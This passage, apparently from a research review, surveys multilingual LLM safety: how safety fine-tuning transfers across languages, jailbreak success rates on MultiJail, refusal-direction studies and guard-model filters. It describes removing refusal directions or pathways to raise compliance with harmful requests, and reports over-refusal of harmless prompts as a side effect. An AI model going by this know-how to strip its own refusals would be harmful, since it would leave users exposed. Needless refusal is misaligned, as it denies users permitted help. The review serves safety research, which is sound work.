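| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |

SFT and DPO together lowered attack success in all four models. SFT alone lowered it in three, but the rate rose slightly in Apertus-v1.5, which started at only 2.3%. The fall in Olmo, Llama and the first Apertus was far larger than the margin of error.

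Over-refusal rose sevenfold in Olmo over the course of training, hardly changed in Llama, and fell in both Apertus models. Three of the four models ended close to 6%, after starting between 4.5% and 23.2%. The training may overwrite what developers had taught the models about harmless requests, making cautious models less cautious and permissive models more cautious. Olmo doesn't fit this pattern, and four models, two of them from one family, are too few to establish it.

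In relative terms, attack success fell about as much outside English as in English. The two training stages removed 84% of Apertus-8B's unsafe answers in English and 86% on average across the 60 languages. The figures were 77% and 87% for Olmo, and 98% and 87% for Llama. In percentage points, all three models improved more on average across the 60 languages than in English.

The side effects of SFT varied much more across languages. Olmo's over-refusal in English stayed at 10.3% after SFT, while its average across languages rose tenfold. Llama's stayed at 6.4% in English, while its average tripled. In Apertus-8B, English over-refusal halved, from 20.8% to 10.2%, while the average rose slightly. A developer who tested only in English would have seen no increase in over-refusal in any of these models. DPO then reversed most of the increase in Llama and Apertus, but much of it remained in Olmo.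 After both stages, Olmo refused 45.1% of harmless prompts in Swahili, up from 0.3%, and 43.6% in Estonian, up from 0.4%.

Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models relabel parts of a sample of 5,000 answers from Llama and Apertus-8B. Most of the rise in over-refusal after SFT disappeared when they counted only full refusals, so most of the added refusals were partial or hedged answers. Attack success still fell under the new labels, by 6.5 to 17.0 percentage points depending on the model, test and judge, compared with 8.4 to 13.7 points under the original judge. The sample contained no answers from Olmo, which had the largest rise in over-refusal, so that result depends on a single judge.

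Olmo's attack success rate rose only in Amharic, perhaps because before training it could not give useful answers in that language, harmful or not, and so looked safer than it was. The Amharic training data are probably not the cause, because they lowered the rate from 31.8% to 1.3% in Apertus and from 15.3% to 3.6% in Llama. Olmo refused almost no harmless Amharic prompts before or after training (0.6% and 0.0%), and the training may have taught it to answer in Amharic but not to refuse. Reading its answers would show whether this is what happened.

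The training also made the models worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama's score fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, Apertus-8B's from 63.3% to 51.4% and Olmo's from 83.0% to 76.2%. The effect on general knowledge was less consistent. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Llama lost 8.4 points and Apertus-8B lost none. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data in the training mix caused these losses, rather than the safety data.

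Their runs on base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, partly support this. Safety data alone left the maths score of the Apertus-v1.5 base model almost unchanged, at 66.8% compared with 67.6%, but adding the general data lowered it to 58.0%. In the first Apertus, however, the score dropped by about five points with or without the general data. The fall in attack success doesn't seem to depend on the general data. SFT on the first Apertus base model brought the rate to 3.0% with safety data alone and 3.3% with both.

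### Languages missing from the training data

Sixteen of the 60 test languages, including Catalan, Urdu, Welsh and Zulu, do not appear in the training data. Attack success fell almost as far in these sixteen as in the 43 non-English training languages, which suggests that models do not learn to refuse separately in each language.

| Model | 43 training languages | 16 other languages |
|---|---|---|
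| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% to 2.8% | 15.1% to 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% to 2.0% | 16.0% to 2.1% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% to 1.1% | 11.0% to 2.3% |

Hausa and Zulu account for most of the remaining gap in Apertus. The success rate of attacks on it fell only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu. The average for the other 14 languages is 1.4%, close to the 1.1% in the training languages.

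Many of the sixteen languages have close relatives in the training data, such as Croatian and Serbian for Bosnian or Hindi for Urdu, which makes this an easier test than it looks. But these relatives can't fully explain the improvement. Apertus's rates fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque and 1.3% in Georgian, neither of which has a relative in the training data. Zulu improved the least, even though the training data included Swahili, a related language.

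The results for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts, are a little less reassuring. In the per-language results, Llama's average over-refusal barely changed in the training languages (from 4.6% to 4.8%) but rose from 4.0% to 6.8% in the other sixteen. Over-refusal rose in Basque, Irish and Welsh in all three models, and Llama's rate in Irish rose from 0% to 14.8%. Some of these figures may be based on few answers, since the judge could score fewer than 30 in at least one language.

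Safety training also carried over to new languages in a smaller experiment with a different model. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-2-9B on translated harmful requests and safe answers. They updated under 1% of its parameters, chosen because they seemed to be involved in refusals. They left Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali out of the training data one at a time and tested each model on the language left out. The average MultiJail rate in these languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali.

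### Training only in English

These experiments still used several languages, and some used dozens. Most developers have far more safety data in English than in any other language, so in practice it matters more whether English data alone is enough.

Whether safety training carries over to other languages differed sharply between two models of the same size. Shin and Hwang gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B the same English safety training that had made Llama-3.1-8B safer in Korean and Swahili. The table shows how often MultiJail attacks succeeded before and after the training, as judged by Gemma 3 for languages other than English.

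| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2% to 0.6% | 21.9% to 1.9% |
| Korean | 37.8% to 11.8% | 10.7% to 6.6% |
| Bengali | 42.8% to 20.0% | 32.0% to 31.5% |
| Telugu | 47.4% to 31.5% | 50.0% to 51.2% |
| Swahili | 55.9% to 33.4% | 72.9% to 75.8% |

Both models learned to refuse in English, but only Llama became clearly safer in all four other languages. The second judge, Qwen3Guard, gave much lower rates than the first for Qwen3-8B in Swahili, but it also found a slight rise, from 27.2% to 31.4%. How well English training carries over therefore depends on the model, and testing only Llama would have made the results look too optimistic.

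Miao and colleagues got a similar result for Qwen3-8B with their own method. English-only training did not reduce unsafe answers on MultiJail, although it did on AdvBench-x, another set of translated harmful requests. After this training, the model gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of MultiJail prompts on average. The rate before training is uncertain. The paper gives 15.2% for MultiJail and 22.8% for AdvBench-x, but the two figures seem to be swapped, because Qwen3-8B does worse on MultiJail in the paper's other tables. Neither figure is higher than 23.4%, so the MultiJail finding holds either way. Adding translated examples lowered the MultiJail rate to 8.3%.

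In Gemma-2-9B, English-only training cut the rate from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding the translations lowered it further to 2.3%. To check for over-refusal, Miao and colleagues used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. With training in both English and other languages, the refusal rate fell in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B. XSTest is in English, so it would miss the kind of damage that SFT did to Olmo in Swahili.

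Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, varied the training languages more systematically. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages and pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal and a harmful answer. To observe refusal returning, they started from versions of Llama 3.1 in which others had disabled it, then trained these models with DPO on different mixes of languages. The table shows attack success on new RefusEU prompts. The low-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, though most are well resourced compared with Swahili.

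| Training languages | Training pairs | 8B model, high-resource | 8B model, low-resource | 70B model, high-resource | 70B model, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal disabled) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
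| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety training in English alone is not enough. Their 70B results support this conclusion. The English-only model gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of Slovenian prompts and 13.5% of Slovak ones, and training on all twelve languages brought both rates below 2%. Training on the six high-resource languages produced rates in between. At 8B, however, the English-only model gave unsafe answers less often on average than the model trained on a balanced mix of all twelve languages (2.5% compared with 3.5%), although the paper's text describes the balanced mix as the best at both sizes.

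The twelve-language mix also has twelve times as many pairs as the English one, so the model trained on it may have benefited from the extra examples rather than the extra languages. A comparison with a model trained on 34,668 English pairs would separate the two effects.

The paper compares languages using equal amounts of data, training the 8B model on one language per run. Training in English carried over best, with an average attack success rate of 2.5% across the 12 test languages, and training in Latvian carried over worst, with 20.8%. In seven of the 11 other languages, training in English made the model safer than training in the language itself did. In Latvian, for example, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Training in Latvian left the English rate at 35.0%. English may be a better language for safety training, or the English data may be better,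 since language models wrote the prompts and answers and probably write better English than Latvian. The models had also learned to refuse in English before others disabled that behavior, which could make English refusals easier to restore.

After English-only training, the share of the 8B model's answers in the user's own language dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model still answered in the right language almost every time. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test changed by less than a point on average for both models, but the 8B model's writing got worse, especially in low-resource languages.

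None of these tests counts refusals of harmless requests, which is a serious gap because every RefusEU training pair rewards a refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues used MultiJail to test a public RefusEU model trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attacks succeeded at most 0.1% of the time in every group of languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which RefusEU does not cover. These low rates could mean that the safety training transfers very well from European languages, or that the model refuses nearly everything.

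### Using English as the target

Translating safety data into a low-resource language produces noisy examples, and ordinary preference training learns from the noise too. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, propose a method that uses the model's own behaviour in English as the standard for other languages. It relies on the reward gap, a measure of how much more probable a safe answer $y_w$ is than an unsafe answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$:

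$$RG = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l\mid x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer. Dividing by the answer's length $|y|$ keeps long harmful answers from looking improbable just because they are long. A gap of zero means both answers are equally probable per unit of text. On a sample of 100 translated safety prompts, Llama-3.1-8B had an average gap of 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Attacks on it succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% of the time in Swahili.

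MPO trains the model to reduce

$$(\beta\, RG_{\text{target}} - RG_{\text{English}})^2 + \lVert h - h_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Training widens or narrows the Swahili gap to bring its scaled value closer to the English gap. The last term keeps the model's English behaviour from drifting by comparing its internal state on English prompts, $h$, with that of the frozen copy.

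Zhao and colleagues translated 100 English preference pairs into six languages and used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B on all 700 pairs. The table gives attack success on MultiJail.

| Language | Before | SFT | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 9.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 8.6% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 31.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
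| Bengali | 49.5% | 31.8% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 10.8% |

DPO worked well in Chinese and Arabic but did almost nothing in Swahili, while MPO cut the Swahili rate by more than two thirds. On another test, AdvBench-X, the same DPO model's Swahili rate fell from 48.6% to 18.2%. Ordinary preference training can therefore work in Swahili, and how far training carries over can depend on the test as well as the language. MPO's advantage was smaller in Gemma-2-9B, where MPO lowered the MultiJail average from 11.0% to 6.8%.

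MPO seems to do little harm to general ability. Llama's average score in the six other languages rose from 40.1% to 44.7% on maths problems and fell from 45.4% to 44.7% on knowledge questions. Neither test measures over-refusal.

An outside test casts some doubt on the gain. Neuwinger and colleagues ran the public MPO version of Llama on MultiJail and measured an average attack success rate of 3.9% outside English, compared with 3.3% for the original model. The two studies use overlapping prompts but score the answers differently. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as failed only if the model gives a meaningful refusal, so irrelevant answers do not count as safe. MPO may therefore have turned many irrelevant answers into proper refusals, which would not show up as an improvement under Neuwinger and colleagues' scoring. The original model's low rate in their test also left little room for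 improvement. Miao and colleagues report MPO results too, but their figures match Zhao and colleagues' to two decimal places, so they are probably copied and add no independent evidence.

### Combining two trained models

Adapting a model to a language such as Korean often makes it less safe, even when the training data is harmless. Shin and Hwang fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instruction examples in each of four languages, and the success rate of MultiJail attacks in Korean rose from 37.8% to 57.9%. To counter this, they use layer swapping, which combines parts of a model adapted to the language with parts of a model trained on the English safety examples. Combining the two models requires no further training.

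A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each layer $l$, their method calculates how much each kind of fine-tuning changed its parameters relative to their original size:

$$n_l = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_l \rVert}{\lVert \theta_l \rVert}$$

It then divides each figure by the total over all layers to get the layer's share of the change in each model. It takes each layer of the new model from either the safety model or the language model, whichever has the clearly larger share, and averages the two where the shares are nearly equal. Shin and Hwang also tried this procedure on smaller parts within each layer.

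In Llama, swapping whole layers lowered the language-trained models' average attack success rate across Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu from 53.9% to 31.4%, as judged by Gemma 3. Training one model on the safety and language data together lowered it only to 38.7%. The English safety model had the lowest rate of these, 24.2%, so swapping makes sense only for someone who also wants the language training. Shin and Hwang report that the combined models stay competitive on knowledge, reading and maths tests, and beat the language-trained models on maths by up to 4% in Korean and Bengali.

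Layer swapping can't transfer safety that the English training did not produce. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered the Korean model's attack success rate from 44.6% to 6.4%, about the same as the English safety model's 6.6%. In Swahili, where English safety training had not helped, the rate was 73.4% before swapping and 74.3% afterwards.

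## Why does refusal weaken in some languages?

English safety training made Llama-3.1-8B much safer in Swahili but left Qwen3-8B about as unsafe there as before. Attack success rates can't explain the difference, because a model that misses the harm in a request can give the same answer as one that detects it but doesn't refuse. To tell these two cases apart, researchers examine the numbers inside a model as it processes a request.

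There are three main explanations. The model may not recognise harm in the language, so its internal activations look much the same for harmful and harmless requests. It may recognise harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. Or its signals for harm may overlap with its signals for the language of the prompt, so that refusal learned in one language works less well in another.

### The refusal direction

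At each layer, a model represents a prompt as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used these to find a signal for refusal in English:

1. Average the activations for a set of harmful prompts at one layer, which gives $\mu_H$.
2. Average them for a set of harmless prompts, which gives $\mu_N$.
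3. Subtract the second average from the first and scale the result to length one. This is the refusal direction, $v$.
4. For a new prompt $x$ with activations $h(x)$, calculate how far it lies along that direction.

$$v = \frac{\mu_H-\mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H-\mu_N\rVert} \qquad s(x)=h(x)\cdot v$$

A high score $s(x)$ means the prompt resembles the harmful ones. Removing the direction made chat models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But the direction is a simplification. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, dispute that one direction captures all of refusal, and other researchers have found separate signals for harm and refusal, which this subtraction can blend.

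An invented example shows what each explanation predicts. Suppose harmless English prompts score about 2, harmful ones score about 10, and the model refuses anything above 6. If the signal is only weak in Swahili, harmless prompts might score −1 and harmful ones 5. The model refuses neither, but adding 4 to every score makes it refuse only the harmful ones. If the model doesn't recognise harm in Swahili, both groups might score 2, and adding 5 makes the model refuse both. If the signals for harm and language overlap, raising the score may also change the language of the answer.

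Restoring refusals by strengthening the signal doesn't prove that the model recognised the harm. Researchers also have to show that harmful and harmless prompts score differently, or that the model still answers harmless ones.

### The same direction in many languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PolyRefuse, a dataset of harmful and harmless English prompts translated into 13 languages. It measures compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse. Compliance rose from 1.9% in English to 82.9% in Yoruba for Llama-3.1-8B, from 9.6% to 74.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.4% to 56.6% for Gemma-2-9B. Llama also complied with 29.2% of harmful requests in Korean and 25.0% in Japanese, although neither language lacks training text.

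The direction found in English also controlled refusal in the other languages. Removing it raised compliance in every language, and directions found in German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect. Adding the English direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages, though in Yoruba it only lowered Gemma's rate from 58% to 28%. The step from signal to refusal therefore seems largely shared between languages.

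Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to refuse to poor recognition of harmful prompts, because harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct groups outside English. They measure this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. Llama's score was 0.50 in English and only 0.22 in German. But poor separation, at least by this measure, can't be the whole explanation, because Llama complied with just 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba, where the groups were more distinct (0.32).

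Yoruba was the only language in the study with very little training text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages.

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
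| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Here, separation does follow compliance closely. Adding the English direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions found in Bashkir and Tajik had weaker and less consistent effects than the English one, and Ivanova concludes that they do not reliably control refusal in any language. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%.

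The low silhouette scores may also understate what the model recognises. Ivanova measured them at layer 30, where the English signal was most useful, but the Bashkir signal was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25. The study covers a single model, and Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native knowledge of the three target languages.

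The compliance rates depend on WildGuard, the guard model that both Ivanova and Wang et al. used to judge answers. Wang et al. translated the answers into English first because WildGuard is less reliable in other languages. Any answer that WildGuard doesn't label a refusal counts as compliance, even if it is useless. In Belarusian, Ivanova reports compliance of about 24% but an attack success rate of only 16%.

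### Harm that the model recognises but doesn't refuse

The best evidence for a weak signal comes from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), which extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Refusal fell much less between the high- and low-resource groups in Gemma (94.5% to 70.3%) than in Qwen (85.6% to 28.8%) or Llama (83.5% to 32.5%).

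The models still answered most harmless requests, refusing about 10% of them in the low-resource languages and about 1% in the high-resource ones. Yoruba accounts for much of the difference. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless requests and 43.5% of harmful ones, so its refusals hardly depended on whether a request was harmful.

Aziz and colleagues then calculated a single direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even in the worst case it did so well over half the time. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, as expected under the weak-signal explanation. When Aziz and colleagues strengthened the signal in Qwen, it refused more harmful requests, and the lower-resource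 languages needed a larger increase to reach their peak refusal rate.

Adding the direction to every prompt would also make the models refuse harmless requests, so Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations. They strengthened the signal when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and removed it otherwise. They set the classifier's threshold using either data from high-resource languages alone or that data plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The middle columns of the table show the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

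| Model | Before | High-resource data only | With 64 target-language examples | Remaining failures that the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 | 50% |

With the extra examples, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on average, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. Some individual results were worse, such as in Sinhala, where Qwen's refusals of harmless requests rose from 11.6% to 25.6%.

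The last column shows that the models failed for different reasons after the repair. Gemma nearly always refused once the classifier had labelled a prompt harmful, but Qwen often didn't. In Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful prompts and the repair strengthened the signal for them, yet Qwen still failed to refuse more than half of all harmful prompts. A weak signal along this direction therefore can't fully explain Qwen's failures.

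Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge and checked it against human labels on 600 answers. Its labels matched the human ones on 92.5% of them, and most of the mismatches were answers that GPT-4o-mini had wrongly labelled as refusals. On the same Yoruba prompts, Gemma's compliance was 56.6% when judged by WildGuard but 33.4% when judged by GPT-4o-mini. But judge error can't affect the separation of the prompts, because that calculation doesn't use the models' answers.

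### Where recognition itself seems to fail

The separation may partly reflect differences in topic rather than harmfulness. The harmful prompts in PolyRefuse come from collections of malicious requests, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. A model could therefore separate a request about explosives from one about cooking by topic alone. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifier on harmful prompts from MultiJail and the Indonesian benchmark IndoSafety, and it worked well for Gemma, but the harmless prompts still came from Alpaca.

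In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) avoided much of this problem by pairing each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one that has nearly the same wording. For example, one prompt asks for a letter inciting violence, and its pair asks for a letter encouraging peace. The researchers translated the pairs into 17 languages and trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the multilingual Aya-Expanse-8B.

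In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the classifiers still ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one at least 85% of the time. Yet Qwen and Aya failed to refuse about 95% of harmful requests in Swahili. This is good evidence that a model can detect harm without refusing, because topic can't explain how the classifiers separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Yoruba and Zulu, however, the classifiers did little better than chance in the later layers of all three models.

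The Yoruba result conflicts with that of Aziz and colleagues, who found that harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable in Yoruba. Topic could explain the difference, but Aziz and colleagues also measured earlier layers, which could explain it too. Translation is another possible cause. Ifebi and colleagues used Google Translate, and if a translation blurred the one phrase that distinguished a harmful prompt from its harmless counterpart, the model would seem to have failed to recognise harm.

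The two explanations also overlap. Ifebi and colleagues sorted the failures by cause and found that most involved both a weakened harm signal and a weak refusal signal. They found no case in which the model complied even though a strong harm signal had reached the refusal mechanism.

Some models may not understand the request. According to *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10% to 48% of requests in four lower-resource languages. The models gave more unusable answers in those languages, so the share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7%, while refusals stayed near 25%.

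For the same reason, a response that doesn't refuse a harmful request isn't always dangerous. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Llama refused only 9.8% of harmful Amharic requests, but in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, the same model gave unsafe answers to only 15.3%. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but the gap is so large that many of the answers without a refusal were probably useless.

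### Overlapping signals and shared pathways

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) tested the third explanation with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features. For each of eight languages, they chose the five features that best predicted harmful answers and the five that best identified the language. They measured how closely the two sets aligned, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In the late layers, where the safety signals were strongest, alignment averaged 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only about 0.08 to 0.13 in Gemma-2-9B.

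This overlap affected what happened when Upadhyaya and Sikdar changed the safety features. Suppressing the harm features in Hindi reduced harmful answers in all three models. Gemma kept answering in Hindi, and 95% of its answers were fully fluent. Llama and Qwen often slipped out of Hindi, and only 76% and 79% of their answers, respectively, were fully fluent. In Llama, the researchers also strengthened features linked to safe answers in German. This had little effect on the output language because they chose a layer where the overlap was small.

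It is less clear that overlap causes weak refusal. Overlap in Qwen's late layers was highest in Hindi and lowest in English. This fits Aziz and colleagues' finding that the same model refused 66.3% of harmful requests in Hindi and 89.5% in English, the lowest and highest rates among the six languages both studies cover. But Hindi also has much less training text than English, which could weaken refusal without any overlap. The overlap study includes no very low-resource languages, where the failures are worst.

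Miao and colleagues looked for connections between neurons instead of directions. They first identified neurons that contribute to refusals, then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to activate together on harmful prompts or if changing one affected the other. They called these links safety pathways and compared the English ones with those in nine other languages.

English shared a small fraction of the pathways with each of the other languages. Disabling these shared pathways raised the average MultiJail attack success rate from 43.9% to 53.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 43.9% to 79.0% in Qwen3-8B. Disabling the same number of random pathways changed the rates by less than three percentage points. Languages that shared more pathways with English were safer before any pathways were disabled.

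Miao and colleagues conclude that harmful requests in weaker languages often fail to reach the pathways that produce refusals, even when the model understands the language. This is close to the weak-signal explanation, but their experiment doesn't rule out that the model fails to recognise the requests as harmful, which would also leave those pathways inactive.

Miao and colleagues also describe the shared pathways as a bridge that carries safety from English to other languages. If so, English safety training should carry over especially well in Qwen3-8B, which depends on these pathways more than Llama does. Shin and Hwang found the opposite, and so did Miao and colleagues in their English-only training on MultiJail. The shared pathways may be necessary for refusal in other languages but not enough to spread it. Training only the parameters on safety pathways did make models safer, but the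 training data included translated examples as well as English ones.

### More multilingual data or a repair inside the model?

The evidence that refusal weakens because of a weak internal signal is strongest in Gemma-2-9B. Harmful prompts remain separable from harmless ones, strengthening the signal usually produces a refusal, and the signals for harm and language overlap little. Gemma is therefore the best candidate for an internal repair, which worked even without examples in the target language.

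Llama-3.1-8B also has a usable signal in many languages, but the threshold for refusal needs adjusting with local examples. Changing the signal is also riskier because it overlaps with language. Ordinary training may carry the same risk. After Krasnodębska and colleagues' English-only training, their 8B Llama model replied in the user's language less often for several languages. Overlapping signals could explain this, but nobody has tested the connection.

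A weak signal only partly explains why refusal weakens in Qwen2.5. Strengthening the signal helped, but the 7B model still failed to refuse many harmful requests in Amharic, as did the 14B model in Bashkir and Tajik. These languages probably need more training data. If the model doesn't understand a language well enough to recognise harm, as may be the case in Yoruba and Zulu, it may need more ordinary text as well as refusal examples.

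Multilingual safety training seems to work better than internal repair in at least one difficult case, Llama in Amharic. Aziz and colleagues' repair raised the model's refusals of harmful requests only from 9.8% to 32.3%, while Neuwinger and colleagues' multilingual training lowered its attack success rate to 3.6%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the repaired model still failed to refuse about two thirds of harmful requests.

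Training also made Llama worse at maths. The repair needs no retraining and slowed the models by about 2% or less. Aziz and colleagues report that it didn't reduce scores on a multilingual knowledge test. But those scores were only 23% to 35% before the repair, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so the test had little chance of detecting damage.

Before choosing a repair, a developer can check whether the model's activations separate matched harmful and harmless prompts in the language, preferably prompts that native speakers wrote or checked. If they do, a few dozen examples may be enough to adjust the refusal threshold; otherwise, the developer will need more data in that language. Both the check and the repair require access to the activations, which outside users of commercial models don't have. The evidence about activations in low-resource languages comes mostly from open models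 with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the causes of weak refusal may differ in larger models.

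## Do safety filters work equally well in every language?

Companies that use a commercial model can't adjust its activations, but they can add a guard model to block harmful prompts and answers. The guard model has its own training data, so it can fail in a language that the commercial model handles well.

### How a guard model decides

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report by a team at Alibaba on its own guard model, describes a typical process:

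1. The guard model receives a prompt, an answer or both.
2. A written policy lists what counts as harmful. YuFeng-XGuard's standard policy names 28 categories, such as drug crimes and threats, whose exact limits the model learned in training. Operators can add rules of their own.
3. The model picks the category that fits best, or "safe". The probability it gives to that choice serves as a score.
4. If the choice is a harmful category, software compares the score with a threshold that the operator has set.
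5. If the score reaches the threshold, the software acts, for instance by blocking the text or sending it to a human moderator.

In one of the report's examples, an online shop forbids the sale of hunting tools, and a user asks for marketing copy for a mousetrap that also catches weasels. The guard model puts the request in the forbidden category with a score of 0.67. The shop would block the request at a threshold of 0.5, which the team used for prompts in its tests, but not at 0.8, which the team used for answers.

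A change of language can cause errors at several of these steps. The guard model may misinterpret the text or the policy. Even if it interprets both correctly, it may give harmful Swahili prompts lower scores than harmful English ones, so fewer of the Swahili prompts reach the threshold.

### Testing the filter and the model separately

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) asks developers to test the model and the deployed product separately, because safety can be weaker outside English and it remains unclear whether the model, the filters or both are responsible. The brief, published in July by an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

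A product's attack success rate is $m \times a$, where $m$ is the share of harmful prompts that its guard model misses and $a$ is the share of those missed prompts to which the main model gives unsafe answers. In an invented example, the guard model misses 10% of harmful Thai prompts and the main model gives unsafe answers to 60% of those, while in Swahili the guard model misses 60% and the main model gives unsafe answers to 10%. The attack success rate is 6% in both languages, so a test of the whole product would show no difference, even though Thai needs better refusal training and Swahili needs a better filter.

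Testing the guard model and the main model separately can't replace testing the whole product either. The prompts that the guard model misses may also be the ones the main model is most likely to answer, for example because both fail to recognise the same slang. Multiplying the guard model's miss rate by the main model's answer rate, each measured on all prompts, would then make the product look safer than it is.

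A harmless request has to get past both the filter and the model, so their errors add up. If the filter blocks 5% of harmless requests and the model refuses 10% of the rest, 14.5% of harmless requests go unanswered.

### Scores by language

Developers usually report an F1 score for their guard models. It combines recall, which is another name for sensitivity, with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful:

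$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, that the YuFeng-XGuard team measured on two sets of prompts. For PolyGuardPrompts, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (*PolyGuard*, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate an English safety test into 16 other languages. RTP-LX is a multilingual test of toxic text.

Qwen3Guard appears twice, once for each of its two modes. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, adds a third label, "controversial", to "safe" and "unsafe" for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. Strict mode counts these texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe.

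| Guard model | PolyGuardPrompts: English | Arabic | Average | RTP-LX: English | Arabic | Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 89.8 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 92.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 86.7 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 64.6 | 48.9 |
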